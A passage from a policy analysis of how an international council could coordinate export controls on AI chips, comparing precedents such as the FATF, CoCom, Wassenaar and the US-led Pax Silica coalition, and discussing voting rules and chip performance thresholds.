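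The Financial Action Task Force spread much further. The G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight money laundering, and brought in eight other countries. By April 1990 it had issued 40 recommendations, including one that banks identify their customers. Its secretariat works from the OECD's offices, but the task force chooses its own members and makes its own decisions. It now has about 40 members, including China, Singapore, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, none of which belongs to the OECD.

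More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies. Taiwan belongs to the Asia-Pacific body under the name Chinese Taipei. Governments assess one another's laws and enforcement, and the task force publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks check customers from those countries more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive. The United Arab Emirates, which is not a member in its own right, was put on the list in March 2022 and removed in February 2024 after tightening its supervision.

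The task force expanded in tiers. A few dozen members write the rules, and other countries accept them in exchange for smoother access to the financial system. A chip council could do much the same. The main supplier governments would write the control lists and define the classes of buyers. Buyer countries would join regional groups whose members check one another's import and resale rules, and a country with serious weaknesses would face slower deliveries or smaller quantities. Suppliers could apply this pressure without banks by holding back chips themselves.

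The comparison fails on consent. Few governments will publicly defend money laundering, so they have little objection in principle to the recommendations, even when compliance is expensive. AI chips, however, are legal goods that nearly every government wants more of. Countries may accept checks to keep chips from criminals much more readily than rules meant to keep one supplier ahead.

The UN has made export controls compulsory for all states once, through Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's private trade in nuclear technology came to light. The resolution requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups and to maintain export controls for that purpose. It took effect without a treaty, so parliaments did not have to ratify it.

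The Security Council relied on technical work that the supplier groups had been doing since the 1970s instead of writing its own control list. Its resolution defines the relevant materials as those covered by existing treaties and arrangements or by national lists. A committee with a small team of experts reviews states' reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but it cannot punish anyone. Nearly every state has reported at least once, though many still have weak controls.

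Resolution 1540 suggests that the UN fits better at the end of the process than at the beginning. A small group could write and test the list, and the Security Council could later require every state to have some form of control. All five permanent members feared nuclear terrorism in 2004, and they might similarly fear terrorists or criminals with large stocks of AI chips. But China would certainly veto a resolution meant to keep chips from China.

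### A new coalition

The founders could also bypass all three hosts and invite whichever governments they want. The United States has done this with Pax Silica, a coalition on the AI supply chain, covering minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Its creator, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told the Financial Times that groups such as the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to the work, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

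The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025. The Netherlands and the UAE took part in the first discussions but did not sign. Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025) quotes a researcher at the National University of Singapore who thought a small founding group would make it easier to coordinate on sensitive issues and saw the other participants as an "outer ring".

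Countries in the outer ring soon joined Pax Silica. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, and India soon afterwards. Ten more joined around the time of a summit in Washington in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan. By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A looser statement on AI opportunities had 35 signatories.

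Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 but did not sign the declaration. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later. A coalition outside the UN can make such arrangements with Taiwan without Beijing's approval, although its members still have to decide how far they are willing to antagonize China.

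The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They state that they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and that they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technologies. The rest is mostly about investment, infrastructure and unfair trade practices. The text does not mention export controls, lists or licences, and it is not legally binding. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the promise of access had so far come with no licensing requirements.

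The benefits are vague too. A UAE minister told The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) that membership would speed up Emirati investments through American security reviews and confirm the country as a trusted partner. In a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants wondered what the initiative had to offer without a public plan. Participants also heard that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American AI models.

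The State Department has begun funding a project that would be useful to a chip council. In July it invited bids to build a system that would record the origin of chip and mineral shipments and speed trusted ones through customs. The pilot will run in Panama's ports, and other members could join later.

#### Why the EU hesitated

EU governments argued for weeks about whether to join a US-led initiative. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU splits on US-led initiative* that their main concern was that a new American export control regime for AI chips would strain the single market, in which goods move freely between member states. An earlier regime, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have let ten EU members buy chips fairly freely and put limits on the other 17. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

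France objected most strongly to the EU joining Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, and portrayed it as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Bertuzzi's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). France and several other governments also asked how the coalition would be run, how it related to the G7, and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join and deal with Washington as a bloc. Their case was stronger because Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own.

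The European Commission won over sceptics of joining Pax Silica by narrowing the commitment. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes the statement the Commission sent to governments. Membership would not affect the EU's dual-use regulation or the division of powers between Brussels and the member states, and Pax Silica would complement the G7's work without replacing it. The Commission also wanted Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The Commission signed in late June.

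These conditions would be hard for a real chip council to meet. The EU joined on the understanding that the coalition would leave its export controls alone, but the council would exist to coordinate such controls. The Commission also wanted guaranteed access to chips, which a council that sorts buyers into classes could hardly promise to everyone in advance.

The Dutch government joined Pax Silica in the same week that its trade minister lobbied in Washington against the MATCH Act, an American bill that would restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older lithography machines in China. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the coalition as a place where the two governments can negotiate the dispute. If Washington is going to press for controls anyway, the Dutch would rather discuss them than have them imposed, and this may be the best reason for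 a country with an indispensable company to join any council. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a UAE official similarly said that trusted partners should be part of the process so that everyone applied similar standards.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text that goes further, the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They define the "sensitive technologies" they want to protect as goods, software, knowledge and means of production whose theft or transfer could give a hostile party a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage" over the signatories. They also plan five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security.

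The definition could be a starting point for a control list, but it is very broad. The four export control regimes are based on non-proliferation and international security, so economic leverage would be a new reason for control. That reason would suit a council that aimed to keep a rival behind, but would make little sense for one that only wanted to keep chips from dangerous users.

The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that European governments had raised concerns beforehand about vague definitions and their freedom to regulate. They also disliked the term "super intelligence", which the US government now uses for AI in general after an executive order from President Trump. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione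 di San Francisco”* cited Italian press reports that the EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign within days. The text was the first to define what the coalition should protect, but its initial signatories did not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

Signing did not bring easier access to chips either. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the new American licence requirement for advanced AI chips going there took effect. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department issues the licences. A chip council would need the Commerce Department to take part, or the council's members could spend months agreeing on buyer classes that the licensing office then ignored.

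Pax Silica is the quickest of the four options, and it has already gathered more of the governments a council would need than the G7 has. But Washington launched it, funds it and decides whom to invite, and other members have no obvious way to restrain American policy. Allied governments that want a council because they fear sudden American decisions would get more from a body with its own secretariat and written rules. If the supplier governments can agree on an aim, the financial task force looks like the better model. It has its own membership, an office at the OECD and regional groups for other countries. Pax Silica's working groups could do some of the early technical work.

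### China inside or outside

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but its applications to the Australia Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar stalled, SIPRI reports. It later built more reactors in Pakistan over the objections of other members of the nuclear group, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. In 2016 it led the opposition to India's entry. Membership gave China influence over who else could join but did not stop a sale it wanted to make.

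Bromley and Maletta suggest that the three regimes should reconsider the stalled applications. They hope small steps like this would encourage China to bring its own controls back towards the agreed lists, which they now far exceed. China may be interested, since its white paper from late 2025 stressed its active part in the nuclear group and its engagement with the others. But Bromley and Maletta admit that the idea is "highly challenging" at present.

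Admitting China to a chip council would be even harder, because China is the main target of today's controls. Members would want to share the names of refused buyers, suspected smuggling routes and their methods for tracing chips, but they could not sensibly do so with a government whose companies and laboratories use smuggled chips. If the council worked by consensus, China could also block any threshold that hurt Huawei's customers.

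Leaving China out also carries risks. Beijing has used its control of critical mineral supplies to retaliate against American controls and tariffs, and has also restricted exports to Japan and to some European companies. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could be badly hurt by a decision that mainly benefited the United States.

China also offers its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. It was founded in July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement. It is based in Shanghai and describes itself as a platform for cooperation that helps countries build their own AI. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more about appearances than commitments. It does not control exports, so a country could in principle belong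 to both it and a chip council.

Washington may not allow that. Reuters obtained a State Department draft letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI opportunity statement, warning that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it. The draft did not name China, and Reuters could not establish when it would be sent, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both organisations, Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports. Such an ultimatum would be a mistake for a chip council, which needs help from countries that trade with both sides because smugglers prefer to work through them. The governments of those countries least want to choose a side.

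The United States and China are also talking directly about AI. In May 2026 they said they would work together on guardrails, though The Next Web found few details a month later. In September Washington announced a regular dialogue between the two governments and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", again without giving details. The talks have produced nothing on chips or limits on training, but they let the two governments discuss shared dangers while a chip council without China does its work.

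That division of labour would not work for a cap on training, which needs China's participation from the start, so the talks between Washington and Beijing would have to come first.

A council concerned with dangerous users could treat China as the missile regime did. In 2000 Beijing promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published a control list similar to the regime's. China took on some of the members' obligations without gaining a vote or access to their confidential information. The equivalent for AI chips would be a Chinese promise to apply the council's checks to its own exports. This would restrict Beijing little now, while Huawei has few chips to spare, but would matter much more if Huawei began to sell abroad in large numbers. Beijing would probably ask for easier access to foreign chips in return.

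## Voting rules and vetoes

The council would need a rule for settling disagreements among its members. The four export control regimes all work by consensus, so a single objection stops a proposal. Close allies can work that way for decades, but consensus has been much harder to reach in the Wassenaar Arrangement because its 42 members include both Russia and Ukraine.

### How Wassenaar decides

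A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement that wants to add a type of chip to the list of dual-use goods takes its proposal to the Experts Group, where technical specialists from the member governments work on the wording and the numbers. The group's recommendation then goes to the Plenary, a meeting of all 42 members normally held in Vienna every December. If one government objects, the chip stays off the list, and its sponsors can try again the following year. According to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, adding a new technology can take up to three years.

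If nobody objects, every member promises to require a licence for the chip, but each decides for itself whether to grant one. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. For the more sensitive items, a member that approves a sale that another member refused in the past three years must tell the rest within 60 days, which makes undercutting visible but does not prevent it.

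The members also need consensus to admit a new country, and they have admitted none since India in 2017. They have no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal.

### CoCom

Members of CoCom, the Cold War group that Wassenaar replaced, could block one another's sales. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and grew to 17, mostly NATO countries plus Japan and Australia. Its controls covered China as well as the Soviet bloc. The members never signed a treaty and kept their meetings secret. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, about 30 staff worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris.

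*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study of East-West trade for the US Congress, explains the procedure. Every few years the members reviewed their lists, which covered weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. They embargoed some of the industrial goods and allowed sales of others up to a fixed quantity, the closest precedent for the purchase limits that the proposed council would set. Delegates also met each week to consider requests for exceptions. If a French company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Poland, the French government had to ask the committee, and any member could block the sale.

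Members approved most requests. In 1977 they considered 1,087, approved 836 and refused 31. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refused cases. The remaining requests were withdrawn or still waiting for an answer. Governments also kept some of the hardest cases away from the committee and settled them between ministers, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. The low refusal rate therefore overstates how well members agreed.

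Delays caused more resentment than refusals. The committee was supposed to answer within 18 days, but the United States often missed the deadline because several of its departments had to review each case. Some foreign governments and businesses suspected Washington of holding up their sales to help American firms. French officials complained that members would object to a sale until their own companies could make the same product. A chip council that reviewed individual sales would invite the same suspicion, since most of the chips come from a few American companies with foreign competitors.

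CoCom's unanimity nevertheless lasted for more than 40 years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, attributes this partly to a shared enemy. Most members belonged to a military alliance against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 per cent of their total trade. In 1949 the United States also gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. As the aid shrank, the allies pushed for fewer controls. By one estimate, the embargo list fell from 285 items in January 1952 to 170 in August 1954 and 149 in 1976.

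A member government could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale that the others had refused. Governments did this only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years, according to a State Department official whom the 1979 study cites. Exceptions were probably rare partly because declaring one was embarrassing among allies and because a government could choose not to ask for approval in the first place.

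Companies also broke the rules. In the 1980s, after analysts noticed unusually sophisticated propellers on Soviet submarines, American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. It is hard to tell how much CoCom slowed the Soviet military. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but the CIA soon reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on the Soviet economy, which was bad at using the technology it obtained.

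CoCom ended because its members no longer had a common enemy. By 1991, *Elements of a New Response* had noted that support for controlling dual-use goods was eroding, especially for less sophisticated items. In November 1993 the 17 members agreed to close CoCom, and they did so in March 1994. They wanted a new body that would focus on unstable regions instead of the Soviet bloc, and in September 1995 they brought Russia into the talks to set it up. A group that included Russia could not keep a veto over sales to Russia. In December 1996, when the new group held its first operational meeting, RFE/RL (1996) reported that, unlike CoCom, it could not veto exports to any country. But the founders kept the consensus rule for the control lists.

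### What consensus has produced since 2022

Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so outsiders know about its vetoes only from what governments and researchers disclose. In November 2022, CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* predicted that Russia was unlikely to join any new consensus with the West on the control lists. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said that "certain members" had hampered new decisions, and cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI state directly that Russia has been vetoing new list items, and that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

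Russia has little to lose by blocking controls on chips. Western governments already restrict chip exports to it because of the war, so a new entry on the Wassenaar control list would mostly affect other buyers and add to the rules Russia's own exporters must follow.

The members have still agreed on a good many changes to the control lists, including some in contested fields. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and a revised entry for high-performance computers. The 2023 statement adds controls on equipment for making certain electronic components, and the 2024 statement adds controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and the technology for making some metal powders used in 3D printing.

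In December 2025 Wassenaar's members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The 2025 statement names no new controls. One year is weak evidence, but it suggests that the members can still tidy and shorten the list but have trouble adding to it. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no statement of its outcome had appeared by 5 December.

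Russia is only one reason for the slow pace. Bromley and Maletta note that members can take a long time to agree on additions even without a veto. They also cite reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The US is the most active member, so its absence would hamper the group's work.

### Working around the veto

Members that wanted the blocked controls have adopted them on their own. France put controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors into national law in February 2024. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan took similar steps over the following months. The trade press and think tanks call this approach "Wassenaar minus one".

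The United States gave other governments a reason to match its export controls. On 6 September 2024 BIS created a licence exception that lets American exporters ship certain technologies without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted 11 countries that had adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them. For example, a government that matched the American control on a quantum component would make it easier for its laboratories to buy that component from the United States.

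#### The EU's 500 series

National controls are a particular problem inside the EU's single market, because a company could send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. But under the dual-use regulation, the Commission can amend the common list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted in the international regimes or in treaties.

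In January 2024 the Commission proposed a way to use this power for items that Wassenaar members could not agree to control. The regulation refers to commitments that the member states have accepted, and a state can accept a commitment even if Russia does not. The Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, responded cautiously that year and asked for more analysis of whether the Commission could add such items "temporarily".

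The member states then confirmed their first commitments on 23 May 2025. In September the Commission turned these into EU-only entries covering quantum computers and very powerful chips, among other things. It numbered them in the 500s to set them apart from entries the regimes had agreed. National Law Review (2026) reports that the member states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026. The resulting entries took effect on 20 November and extended the controls to some less powerful data-centre chips and more chipmaking tools. This second round took about seven months, compared with up to three years at Wassenaar, although officials had already worked on some of the proposals there.

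In the last stage of the EU procedure, the European Parliament and the Council can object to an amendment the Commission has adopted, but neither has to approve it. Each has two months to object and can extend that by another two. A government that dislikes one entry must therefore persuade enough others to reject the whole amendment. The earlier stage, when the member states accept the commitments, probably gives a reluctant government more influence.

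The legal basis for the EU's 2026 additions to its export controls is a little awkward. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, the Commission describes them as commitments accepted within Wassenaar, but Wassenaar as a whole never adopted them. An exporter who lost a sale might ask a court whether the regulation covers such commitments.

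#### Does the workaround help?

It has worked well in practice. The EU list applies in all 27 member states, including Cyprus, which is not a Wassenaar member. Norway is not in the EU but copies the list, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that it will adopt the latest changes. Russia's veto has even hurt Russia in one respect, because EU sanctions ban the export to Russia of everything on the dual-use list, so each 500-series entry automatically adds items to the ban.

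Bromley and Maletta make the main case against adopting controls outside the regimes. They argue that this disrupts the work members have built up over decades in assessing technologies, sharing information and coordinating national rules. They also point out that governments used Wassenaar to discuss the items they later controlled on their own. If like-minded states stopped taking Wassenaar seriously, they would lose the place where they prepare these proposals, and the EU would lose the framework that its legal route depends on.

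Taiwan, Singapore and Israel use similar lists without being Wassenaar members. György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, told a conference on the arms trade in August that the lists were a "public good" open to every country (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). A government that copies only the Wassenaar list gets the revised laser entry but not the EU's chip entries. To add chip controls, its officials would have to find the EU or American rules, choose between them where they differ, and explain their choice to Beijing.

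A government can give that explanation more easily when it can point to an international list. The 1979 study observed that CoCom gave Japan a convenient reason for refusing Soviet or Chinese requests. South Korea may be doing something similar now. In September 2026 it added advanced computing chips to its controls, and Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes the changes to updates adopted by the four regimes. According to the EU, however, the new chip controls came from outside the consensus decisions. The EU's account seems more likely, because the chairs' statements mention no such control. Seoul worries about Chinese retaliation and may have preferred to credit the regimes.

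When countries adopt controls separately, the controls also take effect at different times. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once. The United States has announced recent controls before its partners were ready, and Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile chips, chemicals and lithography machines. A chip council could fix this by setting a common starting date, even if it had no other power.

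For AI chips, the workaround is enough as long as the few supplier governments take part. It does much less to prevent smuggling through countries that copy only the Wassenaar list, so the founders should want a common list that non-members can adopt in full.

### The odds of unanimous agreement

A simple calculation shows why large groups find consensus difficult. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members accept it is *pⁿ*. If each member is 98 per cent likely to accept, 42 members agree

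0.98⁴² ≈ 0.43,

or about 43 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent they agree only about 12 per cent of the time, while a group of 12 members would agree about 54 per cent of the time.

Governments do not decide independently. Of Wassenaar's 42 members, 26 belong to the EU and coordinate with one another. If those 26 always acted together, there would be 17 separate decisions instead of 42. With a 95 per cent chance of approval in each, the chance of unanimous agreement would rise from 12 to 42 per cent. Sponsors also soften proposals until they can pass, and they can bring a failed one back the next year.

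The assumption fails most badly for a member that has decided to say no. If Russia is a member and is certain to refuse, the chance of agreement is zero whether there are 42 members or 12. The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items, has 42 countries and the EU as participants, but not Russia (Australia Group, 2026). It recently tightened its control on DNA synthesisers, lowering the threshold from machines that build chains longer than 1,500 bases to those that build chains longer than 500. Biological weapons are easier to agree on than chips, but the example suggests that the council's founders should worry less about the number of members than about whether any of them would gain from a deadlock.

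### Other voting rules

The founders could choose a different rule, but they would have to do so at the start. Wassenaar's members could now adopt one only by consensus, and Russia would have no reason to agree. The table again assumes that members decide independently and that each is 95 per cent likely to accept.

| Rule | Chance of passing, 12 members | Chance of passing, 42 members | Who can block |
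|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 54% | 12% | Any member |
| Consensus minus one | 88% | 37% | Any two members |
| Two-thirds majority | Over 99% | Over 99% | More than a third of members |
| Opt-outs | 100%, but about 11 members apply it | 100%, but about 40 members apply it | Nobody |

Under consensus minus one, a proposal passes unless at least two members object. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE, used a narrower form of this rule in 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia without its consent. The rule would have prevented Russia from blocking proposals alone, but Russia would need only one other objector to block them. CSIS warns that an attempt to push Russia out of Wassenaar could alienate others and produce a "minus several".

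#### Majorities and weighted votes

A qualified majority needs more than half the votes but fewer than all of them. Most EU laws, for example, need the support of at least 55 per cent of member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Under this kind of rule, a council could keep its list up to date even if several members objected.

Indispensable suppliers have a veto in practice, whatever the voting rules are. Suppose 11 members vote to control a type of EUV machine and the Netherlands votes against. Only Dutch officials can refuse ASML a Dutch licence. The other members could threaten to withhold parts or chips, but they could do that without a vote. If the outvoted member supplies nothing, its objection hardly matters to enforcement, although it may matter a great deal to its companies.

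The founders could recognise this by weighting votes according to supply. The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by members' financial contributions. Its biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with over 16 per cent, can block them alone. Choosing a measure would be harder for chips. The United States would have a majority if votes were based on AI chip design, Taiwan if they were based on leading-edge manufacturing, and the Netherlands if they were based on EUV machines. Any single measure would give one country control of the council, and the founders would fight over how to combine them. Buyer countries would have almost no votes, which would make it hard to win their help against smuggling.

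#### Opt-outs

With an opt-out, a proposal passes but does not bind members that declare they will not apply it. The OECD's abstention rule works in much the same way, and CoCom's national interest exceptions allowed something similar for single sales. Opt-outs stop one government from holding up the rest, and they show everyone which government is selling what. But if a supplier opts out, buyers will go to it, which can make the control pointless. As a remedy, members could adapt the American licence exception and trade a controlled item among themselves without individual licences. A member that opted out would lose that privilege for the item.

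Safety rules for ships combine several of these ideas. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects in time is not bound. A chip council could copy most of this. Its counterpart to the Experts Group would propose a change, which would take effect for all members on the same day unless enough of them, or any of the four or five essential suppliers, objected. Other members could opt out but would lose licence-free trade. This would give the main suppliers the vetoes they already have in practice and deny one to a member like Russia.

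The arrangement would suit a council that wanted to keep chips from a rival or from dangerous users, but it would not be enough for a cap on AI training. The United States and China would each refuse to let other countries limit the size of the models its companies train, so both would need a veto, and a cap would change only when they both agreed.

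## Setting the technical thresholds

Once the council had a voting rule, its members would have to agree on the thresholds that determine which chips are controlled. The United States and the EU have already set their own. Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that fell just below the American thresholds, so there is also evidence of how a chipmaker responds to published limits.

### What officials can measure

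Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that reprints the American chip entry, 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) the chip can do each second, in trillions. Data sheets count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula starts with a 2. An exporter can therefore take the trillions of operations per second from the data sheet and multiply by the number of bits. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip scores differently at different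 bit lengths, the highest score counts.

TPP sets a ceiling on how fast a chip can train a model, and it has the best evidence of any chip metric linking it to AI capability. In experiments OpenAI published in 2020, language models' prediction errors fell smoothly as the computation used in training rose, and developers have planned around that pattern ever since. Al Ramiah and colleagues call total training computation "a key determinant of model capabilities". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists measurability as one of the main reasons for regulating computing power, since officials can count operations more easily than they can assess data or algorithms.

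However, this evidence concerns whole training runs. A limit on each chip's TPP makes a large run more expensive but does not prevent it, because a buyer can combine many weaker chips.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means those made with processes of about 16 nanometres or below. Density is a rough guide to how advanced the design and manufacturing are, and therefore to how much computing a factory gets from each silicon wafer, but it has no direct connection to how well a model performs. Its main use is to stop companies from getting under a TPP limit by splitting a large chip. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below a limit of 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip.

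Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, in gigabytes per second. It matters most when a model is answering users. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a typical model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the chip has to fetch them from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, which fills 70 gigabytes. Each token then needs about 140 billion operations. Nvidia's H20, a chip it made for China, has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. For a single user the two chips would need:

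| | Reading the model | Doing the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 21 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| H20 | 17.5 milliseconds | 0.5 milliseconds |

The H20 would answer about a fifth faster than the H100. A company with many users can read the model from memory once for all of them, which makes the chip's arithmetic speed more important. On these figures, the H100 would overtake the H20 at around 44 simultaneous users. The true crossover is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the record the chip keeps of each conversation, which it also reads from memory.

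Test results also suggest that memory bandwidth affects how fast a chip runs AI models. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and 43 per cent more memory bandwidth. In the 2024 MLPerf industry benchmarks, it ran a 70-billion-parameter model up to 45 per cent faster, though some of the gain may come from its larger memory capacity. Memory has become more important for training too, because developers now train models partly by having them write out long attempts at solving problems.

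Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters most in training large models. The evidence that limiting it holds back capability is weak, mainly because Chinese engineers found ways around a limit the United States imposed in 2022.

### The American and European cut-offs

The American cut-offs date from October 2023. Entry 3A090 has two bands, and a procedure BIS created that year let exporters ship data-centre chips in the lower band after notifying the government. The EU entry covers roughly the same chips as the American upper band. The National Law Review lists the current EU figures.

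| | TPP | Performance density | Which chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, upper band | 4,800 or more | Any | All |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Data-centre chips |
| US, lower band | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Data-centre chips |
| | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Data-centre chips |
| EU | 6,000 or more | Any | All |
| | 1,600 to 6,000 | 5.92 or more | Data-centre chips |

The oddly precise figure of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one piece. Such a chip reaches both upper limits at once.

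A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 5 would need an American licence for export to China but would not meet either of the EU's tests. A council that wanted common rules would have to close this gap, and American and European companies would lobby for the looser threshold.

The United States has also controlled high-bandwidth memory sold on its own since December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The control applies to memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. A standard stack of the type used in the H100 measures about 121 square millimetres and can deliver 819 gigabytes a second, or 6.8 per square millimetre. The control doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so for a while a Chinese company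 could buy an H20 with the stacks attached but could not buy the stacks separately.

#### The January 2026 terms for China

Washington kept these cut-offs in January 2026 but added a second set of thresholds for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switches to case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may be at most half the total TPP of that product received by customers in the United States.

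The rule names the two chips the government had in mind, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to JD Supra (2026), President Trump had announced in December 2025 that companies could sell both to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by Introl, which installs data-centre equipment, gives figures that show how closely the limits fit these chips. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1 per cent below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

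A tariff introduced at the same time fits one product even more closely. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, part of it applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also meet a memory bandwidth condition.

Outside estimates put the TPP of Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, at roughly 12,000 to 13,000. The American limit of 21,000 is much higher than you would expect from a policy meant to keep a rival behind, because it was based on what American companies wanted to sell. The council could end up setting its limits the same way, since its most important members would also be home to the companies selling the chips.

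The American rule of November 2026 caps the total computing that a data centre may offer to Chinese companies at 12 million TPP. Summaries by law firms mention no change to the cut-offs for individual chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the cap to about 750 H100s or H200s. The formula counts the two chips as equal, but a company that rents out H200s can serve noticeably more users than one with the same number of H100s.

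### Designing to the threshold

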